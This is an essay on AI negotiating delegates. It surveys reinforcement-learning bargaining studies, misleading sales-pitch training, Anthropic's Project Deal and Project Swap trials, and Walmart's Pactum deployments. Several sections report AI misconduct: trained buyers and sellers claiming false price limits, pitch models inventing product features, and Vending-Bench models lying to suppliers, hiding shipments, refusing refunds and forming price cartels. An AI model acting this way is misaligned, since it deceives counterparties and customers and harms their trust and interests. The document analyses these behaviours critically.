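In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3 to negotiate the purchase of real Amazon products. They used 802 products for training and kept 128 for testing. Each product had a public list price, a budget that only the buyer knew and a cost that only the seller knew. A second copy of the model played the seller, and the software blocked it from offering a price below cost. The buyer and seller had six rounds to agree.

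If they agreed, the buyer's reward was

R = (budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

A buyer that pays its whole budget scores 0, and one that pays only the seller's cost scores 1. In the packaging contract, with a budget of 56 cents and a cost of 44, a price of 47 cents would score 0.75 and a price of 45 would score 0.92, whether or not the box was sturdy. Ending without a deal also scores 0, while offering more than the budget or breaking the required format scores −1.

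At each training step, the buyer made eight attempts at each of 64 products. Training then strengthened whatever the buyer had done in the attempts that scored above the average for that product. Liu and colleagues did not penalize the model for moving away from its original behavior.

The buyer's prompt also included an instruction to get the lowest possible price. The untrained models in the comparison received the same prompt, so the instruction alone can't explain why the trained buyer bargained differently.

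### Four phases of learning

The buyer's behavior changed in four phases over 60 training steps:

- **Low opening offers (steps 0–12).** The model had been opening close to its budget. It learned that lower offers led to lower prices, and its share of the surplus rose.
- **Deadlock (steps 12–20).** Its opening offers became so low that sellers often refused to deal. The average reward stalled because the failures, which scored 0, cancelled out the gains from a few excellent deals.
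- **Concession (steps 20–30).** The buyer raised its opening offers slightly, and more negotiations ended in a deal.
- **Persuasion (steps 30–60).** Its opening offers fell again, but this time about 90% of negotiations still succeeded.

The deadlock ended because a buyer could earn a higher average reward by accepting a smaller share of the surplus and closing more deals. A buyer that captures 80% of the surplus in half of its negotiations earns an average reward of 0.40, while one that captures 50% in nine out of ten earns 0.45.

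The buyer got lower prices without losing deals. The researchers interpreted this as persuasion, but they did not test whether the buyer's arguments caused it. The eBay agents had succeeded with hard opening offers and patience in a setting without language, so the same two tactics may account for much of the improvement here.

### Results against three kinds of seller

The table compares the trained buyer with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the best model without this training. The shares marked "about" are the average reward divided by the fraction of negotiations that ended in a deal.

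| Seller | Buyer | Negotiations ending in a deal | Buyer's share of surplus in those deals | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as in training | Trained | 92.0% | 84% | 0.77 |
| Same model as in training | GPT-5.4 | 91.8% | 44% | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Trained | 75.0% | about 54% | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | about 20% | 0.18 |
| Pleading seller | Trained | 76.6% | about 91% | 0.70 |
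| Pleading seller | GPT-5.4 | 89.3% | about 43% | 0.38 |

The trained buyer won almost twice the share of the surplus that GPT-5.4 did against the seller used in training, without losing deals. It kept its advantage against a stronger seller not used in training, but a quarter of those negotiations failed.

The trained buyer may still be the better choice despite those failures. If the packaging contract followed the results against the GPT-5.4 seller, the trained buyer would gain an average of 4.9 cents a box, compared with 2.2 cents for GPT-5.4 as the buyer. These averages already assume that the food company buys from its rival supplier at 56 cents after a failure. The trained buyer would lose its advantage only if each failure cost the company about another 16 cents a box, for example because the warehouse ran out of boxes.

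Reinforcement learning does not always produce a harder bargainer. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two smaller models to imitate example negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then restored the number of deals but eroded the gains in surplus. The researchers attribute this to their reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal.

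### How readily untrained models concede

Before training, Liu and colleagues' buyer took only 24% of the surplus in completed deals and exceeded its budget in about 10% of negotiations. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, a Microsoft Research study by Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), also found that leading models often gave up a contested position after little resistance. The study attributes this to training that rewards models for being agreeable and helpful. A developer would have had to add a fixation on price to these models.

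But not every model in Hua and colleagues' study was so soft. In one of their price negotiations, a 4-billion-parameter model's average share of the surplus rose from 17% to 84% after training. Without that training, GPT-5.2 averaged 73% and GPT-5.5 averaged 98.5%. In the Yale study, o3 also bargained hard without special training. A company that installs a recent model may therefore get a hard bargainer without intending to.

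### False statements about the budget

Liu and colleagues reproduce a negotiation over a bottle of cologne listed at $70. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. The untrained buyer offered $50, then truthfully gave $56 as its maximum and paid it.

The trained buyer opened at $10 and then offered $25. When the seller asked for $35, the buyer noted in its private reasoning that this was within its $56 budget. It then offered $30 and told the seller, "I can go no higher. That's my best offer." The seller accepted. This deal scored 0.79, compared with 0 for the untrained buyer's deal.

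The reward had no term for honesty, so a false limit that lowered the price by a dollar earned the same reward as a good argument that did the same. The researchers describe the buyer's final offer as a successful pressure tactic and do not discuss whether it was honest.

One conversation can't show that training made the buyer less honest in general, and the study didn't count false statements. The seller, which had no price training, also bluffed, saying it could not go below $30 when its cost was $23.24. The trained buyer's opening claim that it was "really tight on budget" closely follows a sample line in its prompt. Human hagglers make such claims too, and a principal might not object to them. But the food company might object if its supplier later learned the real budget and stopped believing what the delegate said about next year's orders.

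### A seller who pleads

Liu and colleagues created the pleading seller by telling the model to act sad and desperate and to beg for a better deal at every turn. They classify this as emotional manipulation and attribute the untrained models' weaker results to "artificial empathy". In their view, training helps a buyer put the economic outcome first.

GPT-5.4's results give this explanation little support. Its average reward was 0.40 against the ordinary seller and 0.38 against the pleading one, so pleading made little difference. It was already conceding too much to the ordinary seller. When the trained buyer reached a deal, it took a larger share from pleading sellers than from ordinary ones, but many more of its negotiations failed.

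Ignoring pleas is useful when the counterparty is software, because anyone can instruct software to beg. But a small box supplier that says it can't survive at 45 cents may be telling the truth, and the food company may need that supplier next Christmas. A buyer rewarded only for price has no incentive to find out whether the plea is true.

The trained buyer's average reward fell to 0.50 against sellers who insulted it and to 0.12 against sellers who refused almost every offer. The paper's main text and appendix give different figures for GPT-5.4 in these two cases, but the trained buyer did better than GPT-5.4 in both versions.

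### Why the study could not detect lost quality

The product was fixed in each negotiation, so the seller could not offer a cheaper version and the buyer could not choose a better one. Each deal was separate, and the study did not measure how the seller felt about the deal or whether the seller would deal with that buyer again. The study therefore shows that a price reward can produce much harder bargaining, but not whether quality or a relationship would suffer.

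Applied to the packaging contract, these results mean that a buyer that takes 84% of the 12-cent surplus pays about 45.9 cents a box, while one that takes 44% pays about 50.7, a difference of $96,000 a year. If the supplier responded by quietly switching to the lighter board, which causes an extra 5 cents of damage per box, the company would lose slightly more than it had saved. If the supplier accepted a smaller profit instead, the company would keep the full $96,000.

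The theory of omitted attributes predicts that a buyer trained on price alone would accept the lighter box. Researchers could test this by running the packaging experiment proposed earlier with a trained and an untrained buyer, telling both only to renew the contract on good terms. If the two behaved differently, that would also show that the training still affects the buyer without an instruction to minimize the price.

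### Training the seller in response

In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (July 2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a seller to bargain with three buyers at once, all copies of the price-trained buyer from the April study. The seller could send seven messages, with no more than three to any one buyer, so it had to decide which buyers to pursue. Its reward was its profit divided by the gap between its cost and the list price, capped at 1.

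The trained seller averaged 0.58, compared with 0.12 for GPT-5.1, the best untrained model. It also closed more negotiations (82.8% versus 68.0%) and almost always sold to the buyer with the largest budget. A company's advantage from a price-trained buyer may therefore last only until its suppliers train their own delegates.

At least one buyer in each of these negotiations could afford the full list price, which was above the seller's cost, so every failure missed a deal that would have benefited both sides. In a second test with five less familiar buyers, the trained seller closed only 70.7% of negotiations. GPT-5.1 closed 95.1% without ever selling below cost, so most of the trained seller's failures were probably avoidable. The trained seller still earned more on average (0.54 compared with 0.40) because it made a larger profit on the deals it closed.

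The seller also learned to misstate its limit. While selling a stroller accessory that cost it $18.75, it told one buyer it could not accept less than the list price of $34.99. It later sold the item to that buyer for $32.50.

Liu and colleagues describe agreeableness as a liability in competitive bargaining. Their rewards counted the profit from each sale but not the buyer's willingness to return. They leave terms such as delivery speed and warranties to future work.

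### Models tuned to win sales

A seller can also mislead buyers about the product itself. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for electronics. Simulated customers read two pitches for the same product and chose one. One training method had the model imitate the winning pitches, and the other also had it predict what the customers thought of each pitch. El and Zou instructed the models to remain truthful.

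GPT-4o then checked the pitches for misleading claims. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description never mentioned silicone.

| Model and training | Gain in win rate over the untrained model | Misleading pitches before training | Misleading pitches after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning pitches | 0.1 points | 0.91% | 1.43% |
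| Qwen, winning pitches and customers' thoughts | 0.5 points | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, winning pitches | 6.3 points | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, winning pitches and customers' thoughts | 5.9 points | 2.28% | 2.60% |

El and Zou's headline result is a 6.3% increase in sales accompanied by a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% is a relative increase, equal to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Qwen's rate of misleading pitches rose more, but its sales barely improved.

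The evidence is stronger for the direction of the change than for its size. The rate rose in all four cases, and did so again when the researchers used a different set of simulated customers, but several increases were within the variation between repeated checks. Real people also chose the trained Llama model's pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

If a buyer's delegate scores quality using only the supplier's description, a model trained to win sales can raise the score by making false claims, without changing the product. El and Zou's customers could not test the goods or punish a false claim later, so a convincing false claim earned the same reward as a convincing true one.

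### Rewards with several terms

A developer can include more than price in the reward. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained language models of four sizes as sellers on contracts with seven to ten terms. On some terms, such as price, the two sides wanted opposite things. On the others, as in the MIT contracts, both could gain from trades. The reward was the seller's own total value from the contract, with a penalty for failing to agree.

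The two largest sellers learned mainly to take value from the buyer. In one version of the training, the buyer's losses equaled 88% and 93% of the sellers' gains, and combined value did not detectably change. With the learning rate tripled, so that each step changed the model more, the buyer's losses fell to 55% and 48% of the sellers' gains, and combined value rose. Scoring several terms therefore made it possible to create value for both sides, but how much the sellers learned to do this depended on the details of the training.

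Every official term in these contracts had a score, so the study could not test whether a seller would neglect an unscored one. However, the reward did not measure the readability of the seller's messages, and readability fell when the researchers trained their smallest model at ten times the original rate. The model's score rose, but 91.6% of its messages contained stray fragments of code. Training at such a high rate can damage a model in many ways, so this is weak evidence that the seller sacrificed readability for a better score.

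For negotiations with several terms, Hua and colleagues designed a reward that rises most steeply around a fair and efficient deal. If such a deal would give the AI 50% of its maximum possible value, improving its result from 50% to 60% adds 0.14 to the reward, while going from 90% to 100% adds only 0.05. The AI has less to gain from pushing beyond a fair deal, but a more one-sided deal still earns a higher reward. The counterparty's result affects only where the curve is steepest, so the AI earns nothing extra for leaving the other side better off.

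## Trials with real goods and commercial use

In the training studies, the goods existed only as descriptions, so nothing could arrive damaged or late. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has run two trials in which AI delegates bargained over real belongings. Large companies have also used AI delegates for several years to negotiate with suppliers.

### A market for employees' belongings

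Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 market in which AI delegates traded for 69 employees of the company's San Francisco office. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their delegate should bargain. Each employee received $100 to spend. The delegates then posted listings and haggled on the messaging service Slack without consulting the employees again, even before closing a deal.

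Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every delegate used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants didn't know about this difference, or which copy would count. The copy that counted was all-Opus, and its delegates listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

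Because the same people offered the same goods in all four markets, the researchers could estimate how much the delegate mattered for a given item. The p-value in the table is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true effect were zero.

| Comparison | Estimated difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Opus instead of Haiku: price received as seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
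| Opus instead of Haiku: price paid as buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Opus instead of Haiku: deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Opus instead of Haiku: chance that an item sells | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
| Aggressive instructions: price received, allowing for the asking price | +$0.95 | 0.275 |
| Aggressive instructions: price paid as buyer | +$0.56 | 0.778 |

The average price was about $20, so the better model was worth roughly 13% to a seller and 12% to a buyer. One seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $38 with Haiku and $65 with Opus. The averages may exaggerate the difference a little, because the delegates chose which deals to pursue and Opus may have found better opportunities.

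Aggressive instructions had no clear effect. Participants chose their own instructions, and Claude later read the interviews to identify those who had asked for hard bargaining. Their items sold for about $6 more, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. Most of the $6 difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for asking price. This adjustment may remove too much of the effect, since a high asking price is itself a way to bargain hard.

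The trial was also too small to rule out an effect. Judging from the p-value for buyers, the margin of error is roughly $4 either way, so the true effect of aggressive buying could be anywhere from saving about $3 an item to paying about $4 more. A saving of $3 would be larger than the gain from the better model. Anthropic points out that a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra found that people's prompts affected their agents' results.

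### Participants who did not notice

Before anyone knew which of the four markets was real, Anthropic showed participants their results from all four and asked for their opinions. Of the 28 people who had used Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. Participants' satisfaction with individual deals was 0.22 points higher for Opus on a seven-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance. They rated the two models' deals as equally fair.

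Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. With only 28 people, though, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the usual statistical test to detect a difference. If 70% of all users preferred Opus, a trial this size would miss that preference about half the time. Some participants may also have noticed but not cared, because they stood to lose only a couple of dollars on a secondhand item.

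Even so, the result should worry a principal who judges a delegate by her own satisfaction. The participants could compare four outcomes for the same belongings, whereas the food company sees only one. If its delegate returns with a price of 47 cents, the purchasing manager will compare that with last year's 50 and be pleased. She cannot know that a better delegate would have got 46 from the same supplier, or the same price with a longer warranty. Ratings of completed deals also leave out the deals a weak delegate missed.

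Her satisfaction at signing would be an even poorer guide to quality. In Project Deal, the participants completed the survey before they exchanged anything, so their answers could not reflect the condition of the goods. The sellers were also offering things they already owned, so they could not supply a cheaper version. Like the simulations, the trial could not detect a loss of quality, even though it used real goods.

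At the exchange, one participant found that his delegate had bought him exactly the same snowboard he already had. The delegate had judged his taste well, but nobody had told it what he owned. Measured by price, the purchase would have counted as a success if the snowboard was cheap.

A manager who stops trusting her own satisfaction may rely on the reported saving instead, because it is a number, but this would bring back the multitask problem. A better approach would be to give several delegates the same practice negotiation and have someone who knows about boxes compare the draft contracts, including the terms that have no price. This takes an expert's time, but only when the company is choosing or replacing a delegate.

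### Trading books with ruthless and considerate delegates

Anthropic's second trial, Project Swap, tested what a delegate can learn about its principal. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away. Each employee chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, then sent a delegate to trade for a better book. There were 201 participants, according to Colliander (2026) in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, an article in the Swedish business publication Realtid.

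The participants also ranked ten books themselves, so the researchers could check how well each delegate understood its principal's preferences. For any two books, the delegate's ranking agreed with its principal's 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but a delegate choosing between two books would still pick the wrong one about 39% of the time.

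The delegates traded well with what they knew, but the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about their principals. This suggests the food company would gain more by spending an extra half hour explaining how it uses its boxes than by telling its delegate to be tougher.

The researchers then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. They told half the delegates to be ruthless, and the other half to also make sure that everyone got a book they liked. Colliander reports that the ruthless delegates did 0.02 better on a scale from 0 to 1, and that upgrading from Haiku to Opus brought a gain six times as large, about 0.12. Because the researchers assigned the instructions, this is better evidence about the effect of instructions than Project Deal, where the people who gave tough instructions may also have had different goods or expectations.

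Some of the ruthless delegates' small advantage may have come at other participants' expense. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, says that some of the more cooperative delegates knowingly accepted books lower on their principals' lists so that every participant could take one home. If the ruthless delegates gained from such concessions, their advantage would shrink as more people chose ruthless delegates, because fewer delegates would make them. A principal thinking only of herself would still have a slight reason to choose the ruthless instruction, and the case for mild instructions depends partly on how much ruthlessness harms everyone else.

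These results also may not apply to other models, because every delegate in both trials was a Claude model. A Claude model told to be ruthless may still show some restraint because of its earlier training. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that training on price can change a delegate's bargaining far more than a sentence in its instructions can.

Unlike most studies of AI negotiation, Project Swap measured something close to quality, because it scored how well a book suited its reader. But the score came from people's stated preferences about books they might not have read, so it could reflect how appealing a book's description was rather than how much the reader would enjoy the book.

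The researchers compare AI delegates with human representatives such as American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price for a client. According to Colliander, they suggest that AI delegates may need a similar certificate and a test of whether they have understood their clients. The test seems more useful for protecting unmeasured terms, since a delegate could satisfy a best-price rule by buying the lighter box. Anthropic has also explored having users sign a document that sets out the delegate's task and rules, according to 凤凰网's summary of a Financial Times report. Such a document could include goals other than price, but only if the user thinks to list them.

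### Walmart's pilot with Pactum

The best-known commercial deployment predates today's language-model agents. Martin Rand, a former commercial director at Monsanto's digital farming division, co-founded Pactum to automate contract negotiations for large companies. Its customers included Walmart by April 2021 (Fortune, 2021).

Walmart had more than 100,000 suppliers and too few buyers to negotiate with all of them. About 20% of the suppliers had signed standard terms that often went unnegotiated, according to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*. Hiring more people to negotiate with these small suppliers would have cost more than it saved. A chatbot from Pactum could talk to many of them at once, each at its own pace.

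In the pilot, Walmart invited 100 such suppliers to negotiate with the chatbot, according to the trade conference ProcureCon Supply Chain. They supplied goods and services for Walmart's own use, such as shopping carts and fleet services. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of them, against a target of 20%, in an average of 11 days. Walmart saved 1.5% of the spending it negotiated and gained more time to pay.

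These figures don't show that the chatbot bargained better than a person. Walmart would otherwise not have negotiated with many of these suppliers, so even a modest saving was an improvement. Anyone who opened a new conversation with the suppliers might have obtained some of that saving.

A saving of 1.5% on the packaging contract would be about $14,000 a year, or 0.7 cents a box. In the earlier example, each lighter box caused an extra 5 cents of damage, so the food company would lose the whole saving if the supplier responded to the discount by using lighter board for one box in seven. A buyer would hardly notice such a change unless it tested the boxes.

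Walmart asked suppliers for their views, and 83% of those who had reached an agreement and gave interviews said the system was easy to use. They liked being able to make a counteroffer and to think it over. The president of MIWE, which makes bakery equipment, said that in meetings he often had to answer questions he had not seen in advance. The figure leaves out suppliers who failed to reach a deal, who were probably the least happy. It also covers only the negotiation process, and a supplier can find a chatbot convenient but still serve a friendlier customer first when stock runs short. Walmart and the shipping company Maersk, which ran its own pilot, both had some difficulty balancing automation with suppliers' need for personal contact.

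### Who pays for longer payment terms

Longer payment terms are easy to score, but they are hard to reconcile with a gain for both sides. The buyer keeps its money longer, while the supplier has to wait for it and may need to borrow in the meantime.

The 30 extra days in the earlier packaging example are worth about $6,200 a year to the food company, which borrows at 8%. They cost a smaller supplier that borrows at 12% about $9,300. Together the two sides lose about $3,100 a year, even though the delegate's score goes up. Both would gain if the company instead paid 30 days sooner and the supplier cut its price by between $6,200 and $9,300 a year. A delegate told to lengthen payment terms would not look for that trade.

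The loss could also affect quality. In the earlier example of repeated dealing, the supplier needed at least $6,700 a year in profit from the relationship to keep its promise of good board. If it starts with $10,000 and later payment costs it $9,300, it has only $700 left and would do better to use the weaker board. The company could not tell this from the price per box. A supplier with a larger profit could absorb the cost, and later payment would cost a supplier with cheap credit very little.

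The size of Walmart's gain on payment terms is uncertain because accounts of the pilot differ. In the original wording, terms were extended "to an average of 35 days", while ProcureCon Supply Chain describes an average extension of 35 days. At an interest rate of 8%, an extra 35 days would be worth almost 0.8% of the spending, about half as much as the price savings. If Walmart had instead moved from 30 days to 35, the gain would be only 0.1%.

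### Deployments in 2025 and 2026

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone now use AI negotiators at scale to reach binding agreements, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Walmart uses Pactum's agents to negotiate payment terms and price discounts, Procurement Magazine (2026) reports. Both are measured terms, as multitask theory would predict for a task that companies choose to automate.

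Companies give their AI negotiators different amounts of authority. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, an article from MIT's Center for Transportation & Logistics, reports that Walmart's system negotiates restocking terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval. At Maersk, an expert approves the final agreement. Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom have used partly autonomous systems for maintenance and operations contracts, where the quality of the work matters a great deal and is harder to specify than a physical product such as a shopping cart.

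Maersk's system got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier. It may have learned which trades suited that supplier, such as a lower price in return for steadier volume. It may also have learned how much the supplier would concede, in which case each round left the supplier less profit to maintain its service. Price data alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Most of the remaining figures come from Pactum, which has a commercial interest in them. Pactum says that more than 50 companies run $55 billion of spending through its product, but this figure doesn't measure savings. In *Capture savings*, Pactum advertises campaigns in which a company sets a request and its limits once, and agents then negotiate it with every supplier included. Its first example is longer payment terms.

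| Company | Reported result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart (pilot) | Agreement with 64% of suppliers, 1.5% saving, more time to pay | Published account of the pilot |
| Honeywell | More than 2,500 negotiations, payment terms "improved" by 10%, 80% supplier engagement | Vendor |
| Unnamed Fortune 50 retailer | Average early-payment discount of 1.5% | Vendor |
| Pactum's suppliers in general | 90% called it their easiest negotiation ever | Vendor |
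| Vodafone | Significant savings with high-quality service | MIT CTL, without a figure |

Honeywell's 10% improvement in payment terms may be worth less than it sounds. If its suppliers previously waited 60 days to be paid, they would now wait 66, which at 8% interest would be worth about 0.13% of Honeywell's spending. The change is also an improvement only for Honeywell, since the terms got worse for its suppliers.

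Pactum's *a Fortune 50 retailer achieves 1.5% savings through early payment discounts* reports the retailer's discount and no change in the standard number of payment days. If the retailer pays no earlier than before, the discount is a price cut. If it pays a month earlier, the supplier is in effect borrowing at about 18.5% a year, which makes sense only for a firm that badly needs cash. The retailer could be Walmart, so this case and the pilot may not be independent evidence.

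The 90% approval figure has the same weakness as the survey in Project Deal. A supplier can find a negotiation easy without knowing whether a person or a better AI delegate of its own would have obtained better terms. It may even find the negotiation easy because it had little chance to argue.

Only Vodafone's result includes a statement about quality, and no measurement supports it. No figure in the table covers defects, late deliveries or the share of suppliers still trading with the buyer a year later. These companies may have seen no harm, particularly since several started with standard goods and small suppliers, where a specification protects the buyer fairly well. But a lack of harm in those cases would be weak evidence about custom products or suppliers that are hard to replace.

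Large buyers could test whether AI negotiators save them money overall by using records they probably already keep. A company planning a campaign of AI negotiations could start with a randomly chosen half of its suppliers and leave the others on their existing terms for a year. It could then compare the two groups on price, faults, delivery times and supplier departures. If the first group's savings exceeded any extra cost from poorer goods and lost suppliers, the company would know that the campaign had saved money overall, at least over that year.

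## Harm to counterparties and third parties

A company that compared two groups of suppliers in this way would learn whether AI negotiation had saved it money, but not how much the campaign had harmed the suppliers or their workers.

### Where a two-cent discount comes from

Suppose the food company's delegate gets the price of a box down from 47 cents to 45. If the delegate is scored on price, its score improves by the same amount no matter how the supplier makes up the difference. The table shows who gains and who loses, in cents per box, compared with no deal.

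| What happens | Buyer | Supplier | Workers at the box plant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sturdy box at 47 cents | 9 | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| Same box at 45; the supplier accepts less profit | 11 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Lighter box at 45 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Same box at 45; the supplier saves 2 cents through longer shifts and less maintenance | 11 | 3 | −4 | 10 |

If the supplier accepts less profit, 2 cents move from one firm to another and the total value stays at 12 cents. This transfer may be unfair to a small family firm, or welcome if the supplier had been overcharging, but it isn't a loss to society. Using lighter board destroys 3 cents of value, and a failed negotiation destroys all 12.

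Longer shifts and badly maintained machines benefit both firms but cause the workers 4 cents' worth of injuries and exhaustion. Society loses because this harm exceeds the saving. If the supplier had instead only cut the workers' wages by 2 cents, that would have been another transfer.

### Why a principal may not want to know

The food company loses money if its delegate accepts weak boxes, so it has a reason to start measuring their strength. But the supplier's longer shifts save the company $40,000 a year, and an audit of working hours would cost money and might oblige it to pay more for its boxes. Here the delegate has done exactly what the company wanted but harmed someone else, which differs from the multitask problem, where the agent fails the principal.

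Experiments suggest that people use ignorance in this way. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had people choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each. About three quarters chose the equal split. In another version, people didn't know what the stranger would receive but could find out for free by clicking a button. Nearly half didn't click, and when the payoffs were in fact the same as before, little more than a third chose the equal split.

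Delegating to an AI may have a similar effect. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but at most 16% were honest when they instead set an AI's goal on a scale from accuracy to profit. Likewise, a purchasing manager who sets a price target never has to ask for longer shifts, even if the supplier lengthens them to meet the target.

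A company that doesn't care about its suppliers' workers may still fear bad publicity about their working conditions, which gives it some reason to check them.

### Price pressure in garment factories

Clothing brands mostly buy from independent factories, whose workers have no say in the price. In *Binding Power* (2018), the labor scholar Mark Anner reported that prices paid to Bangladeshi factories had fallen by 13% since the Rana Plaza building collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. In his account, brands' pressure for lower prices holds down wages, while their short deadlines and irregular orders lead to forced overtime and faster work.

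Wages are vulnerable because a factory has little control over its other costs. Suppose it sells a shirt for $5, of which $3 pays for fabric and $1 for labor. A 5% price cut costs the factory 25 cents, equal to a quarter of its labor cost. If it has room, the factory can accept less profit or organize its work better, but otherwise labor is the easiest cost to cut.

Falling prices and poor conditions can occur together without the first causing the second. Brands may choose countries where governments suppress unions, and weak labor rights would then help explain the low prices.

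Anner's survey of Bangladeshi suppliers in March 2020 shows more clearly how buyers' decisions affect workers, because the pandemic made many brands cancel orders at once. Most of the cancelling buyers refused to pay for materials the factories had already bought. More than a million workers lost their jobs or were sent home, most without the pay or severance they were owed. The suppliers had reason to blame their customers, and a cancelled order hurts a factory more than a discount does. But below-cost orders are common in ordinary times too. In a survey of 1,454 suppliers that the International Labour Organization published in 2017, 39% said they had accepted orders for less than the cost of production.

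The buyers in these surveys were people. An AI delegate scored on price would add the same kind of pressure, but the surveys can't show how much. The delegate would also never visit the factory, where human buyers sometimes learn about conditions they hadn't asked about.

### Unequal agents

A transfer can come from a difference in ability as well as from hard instructions. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over the prices of cars, electronics and real estate. They treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen2.5 models as weak ones. The table covers the 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under every pairing.

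| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Discount from the list price | Average price compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 6.1% | – |
| Weak | Strong | 3.0–5.1% | 1–2% higher |
| Strong | Weak | 11.3–17.4% | 7–14% lower |

A buyer with a weak agent would pay up to about $400 more for a $20,000 car. Sellers with weak agents lost more. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) and the study itself both describe the sellers' loss as up to 14% of profit, but 14% is the fall in the price they received. A seller whose costs are 80% of its usual price would lose 70% of its profit if the price fell that much.

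The average price was $1.4 million, so expensive property dominates these percentages. The weak models were also old or small by 2025 standards, so the gap between models people choose today may be narrower. Anthropic's stronger model still gained 12–13% on prices in Project Deal, so the gap has not disappeared.

Weak agents can destroy value as well as transfer it. In one setting, Zhu and colleagues gave the buyer a budget 20% below the seller's cost, so the agents should have walked away. When the smaller Qwen model was the seller, it agreed to a price below cost in almost 18.5% of these negotiations. If the budget reflects what the item is worth to the buyer, such a sale loses value at any price. For example, if an item costs $100 to supply and is worth $80 to the buyer, selling it leaves the two sides $20 worse off in total.

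A weaker agent may also be easier to deceive. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a model made decisions using overlapping reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. The model could catch the liar by comparing the reports. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. A small supplier with a cheap agent might therefore be more likely to believe a made-up rival quote.

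### A year judged by the bank balance

In most simulated negotiations, an agent can do little to mistreat anyone except name a bad price. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives it many more opportunities. A model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, finding suppliers, haggling by email and setting prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and customers write in to demand refunds. Andon Labs tells the model that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance", so it is rewarded for honesty only when honesty makes money.

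Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) added three models to the comparison. Some of the conduct below comes from the Arena version, in which several models run competing vending machines at the same location.

| Model | Average final balance, playing alone | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it was never charged for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
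| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a discounted price it had requested from its current supplier but not received. The competing supplier matched the false price. In another run, the model multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as an old distributor's price list.

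The lie about sodas moved 35 cents a can from the supplier to the model's business. If such lies became common, they would also destroy value, because suppliers would stop believing genuine quotes and efficient buyers would find it harder to get the discounts they deserve.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena games. A customer who has lost $2 in a machine will rarely pursue it, so refusing a refund costs the operator almost nothing.

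Misconduct doesn't seem necessary for a high score, since the most profitable model never lied. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8, an earlier model, behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. The models differ in many other abilities, so these comparisons can't show whether honesty reduces profit. They also can't show how much of the lying came from the pressure to maximize profit, because every model received the same goal. Testing that would require giving the same model a milder instruction.

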